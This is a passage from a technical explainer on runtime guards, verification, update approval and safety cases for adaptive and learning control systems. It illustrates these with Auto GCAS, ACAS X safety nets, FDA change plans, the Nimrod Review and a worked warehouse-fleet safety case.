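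If a slope or a worn tyre could reduce braking by 0.3 m/s², the designer would have to use *h* = *d* − *v*²/3.4 instead. The vehicle would then need 1.18 m to stop from 2 m/s, before allowing for delay. Hobbs and colleagues describe robust versions of the filter that allow for every disturbance within stated limits in this way.

Hobbs and colleagues compared both kinds of guard in simulation on a similar vehicle. All kept it within much the same region, though the filters were slightly more cautious. Hobbs and colleagues associate chattering with switching and say filters avoid it, but Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, say filters introduce it. Both may be right, because a filter's output can be smooth in continuous time but still jump back and forth when a computer updates it only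 a few times a second.

Switching helps certification because an assessor can examine one fixed manoeuvre. A filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step, so the assessor also needs evidence that it always finds an answer in time. A filter makes more sense where constant interruptions would keep the system from doing its job. The Robotarium, a laboratory where outsiders run their own code on real robots over the internet, uses a filter to prevent collisions without verifying their code.

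### Ground-collision avoidance

The guard with the longest service record is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), introduced on the F-16 in late 2014. It compares the predicted path of a recovery manoeuvre with a digital map of the terrain. If the path would come within a safety margin of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 *g*. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

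In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 *g*. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, while his instructor radioed him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin helped develop the automatic ground collision avoidance system, and its page *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s and says that more than 600 F-16s carry it. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* credits it with saving three F-22s as well. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, and according to Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98 per cent of such accidents.

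The saves are strong evidence that a guard can work in real emergencies, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has few other ways to survive. But counting them requires judging what would have happened without the guard. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that in two other cases the pilots woke during the pull-up and helped recover the aircraft. The untrusted component in all these cases was also a trained human pilot, whereas a learning controller may approach the limits far more often and in ways that no pilot would.

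### Power grids, robots and safety nets

Evidence for guards on neural networks comes mostly from research. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a guard for a neural controller that runs a small electricity network. The guard's switching rule is derived automatically from the proof that the backup is safe. In an industry-standard simulator, the guard kept the electricity network safe even when the researchers attacked the neural controller. Jäger and colleagues gave a mobile robot several verified backups and had the guard choose between them according to the situation, which widened the range of states in which the untrusted controller could operate. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults.

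A "safety net" instead corrects errors that developers have already found. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to reproduce the advice of two simplified collision-avoidance systems based on early versions of ACAS X. They compared the networks with the systems' original tables at every point on a grid of possible encounters and stored the right answer wherever a network was wrong. In operation, a program rounds the encounter to the nearest grid point and uses the correction stored for that point, or the network's answer if there is none.

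| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points, all networks | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Answers the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the tables at every grid point, however poor the network is. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets several of EASA's objectives, including the one on bounding errors with new data, because there are no new data within the grid.

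Between grid points, however, the system gives the advice for the nearest point, which may not be the best advice for the actual encounter, whereas the original tables interpolate. An earlier safety net by other researchers covered whole regions between points, but only for a smaller problem. The study also fixed both aircraft at 200 feet per second in the horizontal case, so it does not show how large a safety net for the full ACAS X would be.

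The saving in memory is also less clear than it looks, because Christensen and colleagues compare their systems, which use far smaller grids, with a table of at least 4 GiB for ACAS X. A plain list with one byte of advice per grid point would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, which is less than either safety net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing the corrections more efficiently would cut the vertical system to about 20 MiB.

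Safety nets suit models that stay fixed between releases. If the network changes, the stored corrections no longer match its errors, and developers have to compare every grid point again. At the speed the researchers measured on a desktop processor, that would take about half an hour, which is fast enough for a new release but too slow for a network that learns during an encounter.

### When the sensor or the model is wrong

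If oil on the floor halves the vehicle's braking to 1 m/s², it needs 2.4 m to stop. The guard still brakes at 1.7 m, as designed, so the vehicle hits the crates at about 1.2 m/s. Designing for the worst floor would prevent this, but only if somebody knows how much that floor reduces braking.

A monitor can also check whether conditions are still those the designers assumed. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the operational design domain from recorded conditions. The method scores how close present conditions are to the recorded ones and treats conditions that score below a threshold as outside the domain. It can recognise an unfamiliar floor only if the vehicle measures something that differs there.

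Bad sensor data can make the guard itself dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed navigation unit that could cause Auto GCAS to roll a fighter upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore monitors the equipment it depends on and stays off if any of it has failed. Duplicating a learned component gives less protection, because copies tend to share faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor instead. If one camera network misses a glass door, a second may miss it too, but an ultrasonic sensor would probably detect it. Engineers have good methods for handling failed sensors and known disturbances, but none for a condition that nobody anticipated and no sensor detects.

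### When the guard acts too often

Users may switch off a guard that raises false alarms. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. Its designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third.

To decide what counted as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and start the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the researchers judged that an automatic pull-up is not a nuisance if it begins within 1.5 seconds of the last moment it could still work. The student's aircraft was falling fast enough to cover about 1,350 feet in that time. For low flying, pilots can choose a mode with smaller margins, but it gives less protection.

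The same trade-off applies to the factory vehicle, which makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million wrongly shows an obstacle, the vehicle will stop for no reason about every 28 hours. Requiring two such readings in a row would reduce this to once in 3,000 years if the errors were independent, but would require another 0.2 m of distance. Dust on the scanner, however, would cause many false readings in a row. False alarms are probably the most manageable type of guard failure, because engineers can measure them in ordinary use and adjust the threshold.

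### When the learner relies on the guard

Suppose the vehicle learns from experience and earns a reward for each fast delivery. Whenever it drives at the crates too fast, the guard stops it safely. If the learning program records only that it requested full speed and that nothing bad happened, it will learn that full speed near crates is fine.

An adaptive controller that learns to depend on its guard undermines the calculation that made the guard acceptable. If the guard fails on one demand in 10,000 and the controller needs it once every 1,000 hours, the vehicle will have a collision about every ten million hours. If the controller learns to depend on the guard ten times an hour, the same failure rate will cause a collision about every 1,000 hours.

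Developers can penalise the learner for every intervention, or record the guard's command as the one that produced the result. They can also count interventions in service and freeze the learner if the count rises. These remedies are sensible, but Hobbs and colleagues describe the best way to include a guard in training as an open research question. If the penalty is too large, a vehicle may learn to avoid interventions by staying in its charging bay.

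### When there is no safe state to fall back on

An aircraft can't stop, but it may be able to circle, and a spacecraft may have a safe orbit. These states are often safe only for a time. A circling aircraft eventually runs out of fuel, so its backup has to include a way to land.

Adaptive flight control is harder to guard. In the earlier pitch example, a backup with its gain fixed at −3 keeps the aircraft stable as long as the control surface retains more than a third of its normal effect. If damage leaves less than that, a small disturbance grows even with the backup in control. An adaptive controller might still save the aircraft, but no verified backup could take over if it went wrong, so the guard is missing in the situation for which engineers wanted adaptation. More backups, each designed for a particular kind of damage, would help with damage that somebody foresaw, but there is no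 general answer for the rest.

### When many units switch at once

Two drones fly north side by side, 30 m apart, at 10 m/s. Each has a backup that flies a circle 10 m in radius, with the western drone turning right and the eastern one turning left. If either circles while the other flies on, they stay at least 10 m apart, so each backup passes when tested alone. If both lose satellite navigation at the same moment and start circling together, they collide after a third of a turn, about two seconds later.

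Simultaneous switching is likely because one cause, such as radio interference or a gust, can affect a whole group. F3269 allows several guards if they do not compete to control the same output. The two drones would meet that condition because each guard steers only its own aircraft, but they would still collide.

Designers can reserve space for every backup in advance. These two drones would then have to fly more than 40 m apart, so fewer drones could share the airspace. A rule that both turn right would keep this pair 30 m apart, but designers would have to show that it also works for other directions and larger groups. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives each component's switching rule from assumptions about the other components, so that the separate guarantees combine into a guarantee for the whole system.

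*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup with a check during operation. In such designs, the backup program proposes a plan and the monitor tests it. If a new plan fails, the machines follow the last one that passed. The researchers applied the method to groups of robots and of F-16s, and proved that the aircraft would not collide even though their neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The proof depends on the model of the aircraft, and checking a whole group jointly requires current information about every member.

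Backups can also conflict within one aircraft. If a drone is about to both hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary, the manoeuvre that avoids one may cause the other. One approach is to deal with the most serious threat first and accept that the drone may break the lesser limit. Another is to plan for all the threats together, which gives better manoeuvres but costs more and takes longer to develop. Designers can therefore resolve conflicts between backups when they know the group and can plan for it as a whole, but not yet when machines from different makers meet by chance.

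### Whether the adaptive part can carry a lower assurance level

F3269 allows the untrusted component to have no conventional assurance. The safety assessment determines how severe that component's failure would be, and this severity sets the assurance level for the input manager, monitor, switch and backup. The demanding evidence is therefore required for these parts, which are simpler to verify.

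This argument works only if the guard covers every hazard that the adaptive part can cause. A guard that prevents collisions doesn't stop a vehicle from blocking a fire exit. The guard and the adaptive part also have to be independent, so that a single fault in power, computing or sensors can't disable both. Unless something limits how often the guard is needed, an assessor can't assume that it will be needed rarely. For a component that keeps learning, the cautious assumption is that it may need the guard at any time, in which case the guard has to meet the whole safety target by itself.

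Authorities have not generally accepted the argument. F3269 itself noted in 2021 that there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such components, and EASA's 2024 guidance gives no reduction for a backup inside the part of the system that contains the AI. ASTM warns against using a guard to make up for a badly designed controller, as do Hobbs and colleagues. Hobbs and colleagues also advise using a simple controller without a guard if it could do the whole job, because a guard adds parts that can fail.

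### Whether a person can be the backup

F3269 allows a human to act as the backup, but the backup must be available when the monitor selects it, and the designer must include every delay when setting the threshold. If a supervisor takes two seconds to notice the factory vehicle's mistake and press the stop button, the vehicle travels another 4 m. That raises the threshold from 1.7 m to 5.7 m, a distance few factory aisles could accommodate.

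On the X-15, Adams was in an inverted dive and had 17 seconds to switch off the oscillating adaptive controller before the aircraft broke up. A person who rarely has to take over also gets little practice, and is likely to find the situation confusing when they must.

An override is different from a backup. Auto GCAS lets the pilot interrupt a recovery or switch the system off, which protects against a false pull-up and helped win pilots' trust. It also lets a conscious but disoriented pilot defeat the guard. A person is a more credible backup for the cruise adviser, because the pilot has minutes to consider the advice and can safely stay at the current altitude.

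## Approving changes and keeping the safety case true

A guard can stop some of an adaptive component's mistakes, but it provides no evidence about whether the next version will make more. Before a new version enters service, someone has to check it and work out which parts of the original safety argument still hold.

A warehouse might have 40 vehicles like the factory vehicle in the last section. When goods need moving, the vehicles hold an auction, as the surveillance cameras did, and the vehicle that offers the shortest time gets the job. No central program plans the traffic, so the fleet is self-organizing. On each vehicle, a small neural network predicts how long a trip will take, and its weights stay frozen between releases. A year after installation, the owner has moved half the shelves, the predictions have got worse, and the developer wants to release version two.

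### The steps of an update

Medical devices have the most developed rules for planned changes to AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out its advice in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The procedure below adds formal verification and a trial period to the FDA's steps. The last column shows one workable way to divide responsibility, but it isn't a rule.

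| Step | Passes if | Fails if | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Monitoring shows lasting drift, or a known fault needs correcting | The cause is a broken sensor or one odd day | Operator and developer's safety manager |
| Data check | The new data cover the stated conditions, and the test data have stayed separate | Conditions are missing or labels are wrong | A data manager who does not train the model |
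| Offline retraining | The documented method produces a frozen candidate | Training does not settle, or someone has departed from the method | Development lead |
| Regression tests | The candidate meets limits that the team set beforehand | It misses any safety limit | Independent test team |
| Formal verification | The verifier proves every required property | It finds a counterexample or runs out of time | Verification engineer |
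| Trial without authority | Logged outputs stay within limits on live data | Errors cluster in some place or condition | Safety manager and operator |
| Staged release | Each group of vehicles completes its set hours within limits | Guard interventions, blockages or errors rise | Operator, and the authority if no approved plan covers the change |
| Rollback | The old version restarts and passes its checks | It cannot read data that the new version has written | Shift supervisor, without waiting for the developer |

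If a step fails, the candidate goes back and the current version stays in service. If the current version has itself become unsafe, the operator should slow or stop the fleet instead of rushing the update.

### Noticing drift

Drift is a lasting change in a model's operating conditions or in the correct outputs for those conditions. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* recommends monitoring inputs and outputs in service for departures from the training baseline. It also finds that practical guidance for this phase is vague and leaves much to developers and operators.

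To detect changed inputs, engineers can use the scores by which Christensen and colleagues decide whether present conditions lie inside the operational design domain. Each recorded condition *i* gives the present condition *x* a score *αᵢ*, which is near 1 if the two are alike and near 0 if they are not. The scores combine as

*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁)(1 − *α*₂) … (1 − *αₙ*),

so scores of 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.8. Engineers then use recordings that they held back to choose a threshold that excludes only a small share of ordinary conditions. Suppose that share is 1 per cent and the fleet makes 1,000 trips a day. About ten trips a day will fall outside the domain by chance, and if trips are independent the number will rarely exceed 20. Fifty a day for a week would be a good reason to investigate.

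This monitor misses any change that doesn't affect the network's inputs. If a new floor polish makes the vehicles corner more slowly, the network receives familiar inputs and predicts the wrong trip times. The developer can catch that by comparing the predictions with actual times, which are available within minutes. An intruder detector can't be checked this way, because nobody reports the intruders it missed.

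### Checking the data and the candidate

Data collected in service, like the fence patrol records, reflect the old version's choices. If version one wrongly expected queues in aisle 9, its vehicles seldom went there, and the data manager may have to send some there to collect the missing data.

The FDA recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the training data, and that the developer prevent access to the test data during training. It also recommends comparing each modified device with both the original version and the most recent one. Without the comparison to the original, small losses could add up undetected. If each release may be one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten releases could lower accuracy by ten points even though each one passed.

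An overall improvement can also hide new faults. Suppose version one gets 300 of 10,000 test cases wrong. Version two corrects 200 of these but fails 100 that version one got right. The error rate has fallen from 3 to 2 per cent, but staff have learned to trust the fleet in 100 situations where they no longer should. The test team should therefore examine the newly wrong cases separately, starting with those that could affect safety.

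If the candidate misses its limits, the FDA expects the manufacturer to record the failure and not implement the change. The manufacturer may test again if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the planned change, such as a faulty test rig. Without that condition, a developer could keep retesting until a poor candidate passed by luck.

### Reusing an earlier proof

A proof about the old network does not apply to a retrained one. Verifying each release from scratch can be slow, but the verifier can often use the work done on the old network as a starting point.

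Many verifiers calculate a guaranteed lower limit on a network's output over a range of inputs. If the limit is too loose to settle the question, they split the problem into cases, usually according to whether one neuron's input is positive or negative. Here is a network with two neurons and an input *x* between −1 and 1:

*y* = 1.2 − max(*x*, 0) − max(−*x*, 0).

The task is to prove that *y* is always positive. Either neuron can reach 1, so a verifier that treats them separately gets a lower limit of 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, which is too low to prove it. The verifier then splits the problem at *x* = 0. Only one neuron is active on each side, so both lower limits are 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. This completes the proof after three calculations.

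Now suppose retraining gives

*y* = 1.2 − 1.1 max(*x*, 0) − 0.9 max(−*x*, 0).

An incremental verifier starts with the split that worked before. The new limits are 0.1 and 0.3, so it needs only two calculations. If retraining had raised the first weight to 1.3 instead, the limit would be −0.1, and the network would actually output −0.1 at *x* = 1. The verifier reuses the old list of cases but recalculates every limit, so an earlier success can't cause it to accept a bad network.

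*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a program that uses this idea and also discards splits that helped little the first time. In its best case, IVAN reduced a tree of 345 cases and subcases to 28 and the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a 43-fold speed-up. Typical gains were much smaller. The ACAS Xu networks in the table give collision-avoidance advice and have 300 neurons each.

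| Change to the network | Networks | Speed compared with starting afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding the weights to save memory | Image classifiers | 2.4 times as fast on average |
| Rounding the weights to save memory | ACAS Xu | 3.8 times as fast on average |
| Random change of 2% in every weight | Five image classifiers | 1.3 to 2.0 times |
| Random change of 5% | The same five | 0.6 to 1.6 times |
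| Random change of 10% | The same five | 0.6 to 1.05 times |

After a 10 per cent change, verifying four of the five networks took longer than starting from scratch, because the old splits no longer suited them. Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2 per cent change is larger overall than most practical updates. But their main tests used rounding, so the gain for a network retrained on a year of new data is uncertain. A developer who expects to use the method has a reason to fine-tune the existing network instead of training a new one.

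For changes confined to the last layer, Ugare and colleagues also proved how large a change can be while the old splits still work. The limit is roughly the margin of the old proof divided by the largest signal entering that layer. In the small example, this is 0.2 ÷ 1, so the old proof still works after a weight change of 0.2. A developer who wants updates to be quick to verify should therefore look for proofs with large margins at the first approval.

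A related method, from *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024), compares the two networks directly to prove that the new one behaves equivalently to the validated one. It uses the network's confidence in its answers to extend the guarantee over large parts of the input space. The method suits a developer who has shrunk a network to fit cheaper hardware, but it is less suited to version two of the trip predictor, whose predictions are supposed to change wherever the owner has moved the shelves.

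Engineers sometimes need to check something new about a network that hasn't changed. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports speed-ups of up to 1.9 times from skipping combinations of neuron modes that earlier checks found impossible. A combination that is impossible over a range of inputs is also impossible over any part of that range, so this helps engineers who are narrowing the operating conditions until a proof succeeds.

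### Releasing a version to a fleet

During the trial without authority, version two runs on every vehicle and logs its predictions while version one bids. Engineers can compare the predictions with actual times only for trips the vehicles made. They also can't see what traffic version two would cause until they release it.

Releasing to a few vehicles first limits the harm from a faulty version. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. The company had sent that kind of update to all its customers at once, and afterwards it promised to release such updates in stages. However, a staged release reliably reveals only common faults. Suppose version two has a fault that appears once in 1,000 vehicle-hours. Two vehicles running nonstop for a week have a 29 per cent chance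 of revealing it, and 20 vehicles have a 97 per cent chance. A fault triggered by a particular date or a seasonal rush can pass every stage and then affect the whole fleet at once, which defeats any plan that relies on healthy vehicles to cover for broken ones.

Staging creates its own problem because the fleet runs two versions for a time. Suppose version one overestimates every trip time by 20 per cent and version two is accurate. A version-one vehicle that is 100 seconds away bids 120. A version-two vehicle that is 115 seconds away bids 115 and wins, although it is farther away. The few updated vehicles will take most of the work and crowd the same aisles while the others stand idle. A fleet running only one of the versions chooses the nearest vehicle, so testing each version separately would miss the problem.

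The developer can convert all bids to a common scale, or update one separate hall at a time so that the versions never bid against each other. If the versions have to mix, a fixed release plan limits how many mixtures need testing. If the new version runs on 2 vehicles, then 10, then all 40, testers have two mixtures to examine instead of 39.

Updates can also disrupt other makers' systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. Following a plan it declared in advance, the first supplier recalibrates its model and improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the ward alarm becomes less reliable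 even though nobody has changed it. The example shows a real gap, because each supplier can follow the rules while nobody is responsible for assessing the two systems together.

### Approving changes in advance

A predetermined change plan lets an authority or assessor approve a series of updates before the developer makes them. Under the EU's AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. CERRE explains that a change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance, the first assessment covered them and the technical documentation records them.

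The boundary is still unclear. CERRE asks, for example, whether routine retraining on new data of the same kind counts as a substantial modification if it slightly shifts performance between groups of people. Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on this, but it had not yet done so in June 2026. By then, EU negotiators had agreed to delay the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028. The warehouse fleet would also have to satisfy the Machinery Regulation, which defines substantial modification similarly.

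The FDA's guidance is more detailed. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022, and a manufacturer submits one with its application to sell the device. The FDA expects three parts:

- A description of the modifications, which should be few, specific and possible to verify. It states whether software or people will put each change into effect, how often, and whether every device will change in the same way.
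- A modification protocol, which covers data management, retraining, performance tests with limits set beforehand, and the update itself, including what users will learn about it.
- An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

A manufacturer that follows an authorized plan can release the changes it describes without a new application, as long as they keep the device within its intended use. The guidance is advice, but an authorized plan has legal force. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it.

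For the trip predictor, a plan might allow up to four retrainings a year on the same kinds of data, but not allow the network to set the vehicles' speed. A broader plan requires more evidence at the first assessment, which has to cover everything the plan permits.

### Whether a plan could cover continuous online learning

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act allows for systems that keep learning, and the FDA's guidance explicitly includes changes that software makes automatically. The FDA suggests setting "guardrails" on the range of automatic updates and encourages manufacturers to discuss them with the agency before submitting an application. Aviation has no accepted equivalent for models that learn in flight.

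It is hard to test a change that takes effect at once. A plan could cover in advance everything the system might learn. For example, if the cruise adviser may scale its fuel estimates by at most 5 per cent either way, engineers can assess the whole range, and no one needs to approve the exact value. Alternatively, each vehicle could learn a candidate update in the background and adopt it only after an automatic test. This works for updates to trip times, which can wait until the night shift, but not for a flight controller that has seconds to respond to damage. It also amounts to a fast version of offline release, and the stored test cases have to stay representative as conditions change.

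Local learning needs more evidence than central retraining, because 40 vehicles that each learn from their own trips become 40 versions operating together. A plan that limits what each vehicle can learn would still need evidence that every permitted mix of versions is safe. A plan could therefore reasonably cover online learning within narrow limits, as long as someone has assessed the whole permitted range. It could not cover unrestricted learning, because nobody can describe in advance what the system will become.

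### What a safety case contains

The developer also has to know which parts of the safety case an update affects. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure. A claim is a true-or-false statement, evidence is a test result, proof or record that supports it, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the two. Each argument depends on assumptions.

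One claim about the warehouse is that a vehicle going straight at a crate will stop before hitting it. The evidence is a set of brake tests at 2 m/s. The argument is that the vehicle needs 1.4 m to stop and the guard starts braking 1.7 m from the crate. The assumptions are that the floor is dry and that nothing drives faster than 2 m/s. An update that raised the top speed would make the claim false even though every test result was still accurate. Developers therefore need to link each claim to the components and conditions it depends on, so they can find the affected claims when something changes.

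Lee, Zhu and colleagues argue that the older practice of leaving a safety case largely unchanged between design changes doesn't work for AI. Some systems depend on models that an outside company updates without notice, so the system's owner can't keep the version the assessor examined. They propose software to rebuild the case with each design or test cycle, an independent party to check it, and a registry of approved versions so that auditors can trace changes.

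### AERoS: a safety case for a swarm

Robot standards mostly deal with individual robots and leave out hazards that arise from the group. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, adapted an existing assurance process for machine learning to cover emergent behaviour. They apply it to robots that run a public cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 guests, where they collect, store and return jackets. The process has six stages:

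1. Engineers set the scope. They identify hazards for the whole swarm, such as robots blocking a critical path, and trace how one robot's failure could spread through its neighbours.
2. They write safety requirements for the swarm and have them reviewed and simulated.
3. They decide what data the robots may use and how to test the swarm. In the cloakroom, for example, robots can exchange data only within 5 m.
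4. They design rules for individual robots and test whether the intended group behaviour appears.
5. They verify that behaviour against the safety requirements.
6. They install it, record where reality may differ from the tests, and try it in a controlled area with a way to shut down every robot.

Each stage has a template argument that is filled in with evidence from that stage, and the six completed arguments form the safety case. The requirements cover normal operation, partial failure and the worst acceptable case. In normal operation, fewer than 10 per cent of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery area at any time. A robot counts as stationary after 10 seconds without moving. Robots must stay below 0.25 m/s within 3 m of a guest. If half the robots lose half their wheel motors, the number of stationary robots must not rise by 10 per cent or more.

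Abeywickrama and colleagues match the verification method to each requirement. A probabilistic model of the robots' states suits the limit on standing still, but motor faults are better checked through simulation or physical testing because a faulty wheel is hard to describe in such a model.

Some of the example requirements need more work. One allows less than one high-impact collision in a day of faultless operation, which means none. Another allows communication faults to increase such collisions by less than 0.1 per cent, but a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The examples also omit the fault that did the most harm in the Bristol swarm experiments, a robot that cannot move but keeps signalling. They already include two other kinds of fault, so this one would be easy to add.

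The team also applied the process only in part. A safety expert reviewed the requirements, and the team simulated all but one of them in a replica of a 4 m by 4 m laboratory, which is much smaller than a hall with 10,000 guests. Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that they have not taken any one example through the whole process and that it does not cover robots that learn individually. Even so, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) takes its requirements from AERoS and criticises earlier formal models of swarms for not using data from simulations.

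### Safety cases that change during operation

A conventional safety case records what engineers believed at approval. A dynamic assurance case also takes in data from service. Suppose the warehouse case assumes that vehicles need the guard about once in 1,000 vehicle-hours, and engineers are 90 per cent confident of this. They give the other 10 per cent to a rate of five in 1,000 hours. In the next 1,000 hours the guard intervenes four times. With independent interventions, this has a probability of 1.5 per cent at the lower rate and 17.5 per cent at the higher one. Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of

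(0.9 × 0.015) / (0.9 × 0.015 + 0.1 × 0.175) ≈ 0.44.

Confidence has fallen from 90 to 44 per cent, and the operator could limit the vehicles to half speed until engineers find the cause. Real calculations have to include many possible rates.

After each adaptation, a self-adaptive system's safety case has to cover a configuration that nobody examined at approval. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) presents a method for this called ENTRUST. Before release, engineers verify the controller that makes the adaptation decisions and write a partial safety argument. In operation, the controller checks possible configurations against a mathematical model, adopts one that meets the requirements, and adds the result to the argument as the missing evidence. This resembles the result checker in the factory cell, except that each check also updates the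 safety case.

The experiments applied ENTRUST to prototype software for an unmanned ocean-monitoring underwater vehicle and a foreign-exchange trading system. The underwater vehicle had to take enough accurate measurements without using too much energy. When its sensors deteriorated or recovered, the controller chose a new speed and a new set of sensors. The trading system chose between online services whose speed and reliability varied. In both, the method produced working controllers and assurance cases that stayed current as conditions changed.

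Two very different systems could use the same argument template, which is encouraging. But ENTRUST assumes that the system under control and its requirements are correct. If the model of a sensor is wrong, the controller will add wrong evidence to the safety case, and the case will still look complete. The experiments also used prototypes, so they do not show whether an assessor would accept a safety case that is completed automatically in service.

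### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot air pipe. The manufacturer had finished the aircraft's safety case only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official Nimrod Review (2009), found that the safety case had missed the danger and that a careful one would have prevented the accident. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

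The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that when people have to show that a system is safe, as a safety case requires, they tend to look for evidence that it is and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

Supporters of safety cases have proposed ways to build that search into the argument. For each claim, reviewers can list the facts that would defeat it and accept the claim only once someone has ruled them out. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents, written by people who know the equipment and use the case to manage its risks. Others recommend independent review, like the separate checking that Lee, Zhu and colleagues propose. But the Nimrod project had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that it had endorsed the work without checking it properly. An independent reviewer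 helps only if they have the time, knowledge and incentive to disagree.

Dynamic cases could reduce the bias or make it worse. A drop in confidence is hard to ignore when it appears as a number on a screen. But in the guard example, 1,000 hours without an intervention would raise confidence from 90 to 99.8 per cent, and that figure would cover only the hazard engineers chose to count. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying were also operational data, and they encouraged false confidence. A list of defeating facts seems more useful, because whoever writes it has to look for what the data leave out, although there is little experimental evidence that it leads to safer systems.

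### A safety case for the warehouse fleet

The case below covers the 40 vehicles and uses illustrative figures. The guard's earlier threshold of 1.7 m was for crates, which stand still. A person walking towards a vehicle at 1.6 m/s covers 2.1 m in the 1.3 seconds between the last clear check and a complete stop. Adding this distance to the earlier threshold gives 3.8 m.

The safety case's top claim is that up to 40 vehicles can move goods in the mapped halls, on dry floors and among trained staff, with an acceptably low risk of injury.

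| Claim | Argument and evidence | Main assumptions | After version two of the trip predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A vehicle stops before it reaches a person in its path. | Proof of the guard; brake and scanner tests | Top speed 2 m/s; braking 2 m/s²; people walk at up to 1.6 m/s | **Survives**, once a test confirms that the new network cannot delay the guard |
| 2. Vehicles need the guard at most once in 1,000 vehicle-hours. With one guard failure in 10,000 demands, the fleet has a collision about every 28 years. | Service records; tests of the guard | Interventions are recorded; traffic is similar | **Show again**, because new bids change where vehicles go and how often they meet people |
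| 3. Every job goes to a vehicle that can carry the load, by a route that avoids closed aisles. | A verified checker tests each assignment | The map and load limits are current | **Survives**, because the checker tests the assignment however the network arrived at its bid |
| 4. Two vehicles never occupy the same crossing. | Model check of the reservation rules for any number of vehicles | Vehicles follow the rules; messages keep their format | **Survives**, if the update leaves the rules and messages alone |
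| 5. Fewer than four vehicles stand still outside the loading area at any time, and none blocks a fire exit. | Simulation; trial in one hall | Up to 40 vehicles; one software version | **Show again**, for each mixture of versions in the release plan |
| 6. The shift supervisor can restore the previous version within ten minutes. | Timed drill | The old version can read current data | **Show again**, because the new version may store data differently |
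| 7. The hazard list covers the ways the fleet could injure someone. | Hazard analysis; independent search for defeating facts; incident reports | Reviewers know the site | **Review again**, starting with what version two lets vehicles do together that they could not do before |

Engineers can use version one's record to support claims 2 and 5 for version two only as far as they can justify treating the two versions as alike. Claims 3 and 4 would need new proofs if the developer changed the checker or the reservation rules.

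The safety case can also fail without a software update. If the owner has the floor polished and braking force halves, as it did on the oily factory floor, claim 1 is false until engineers raise the guard's threshold from 3.8 m to 6.4 m.
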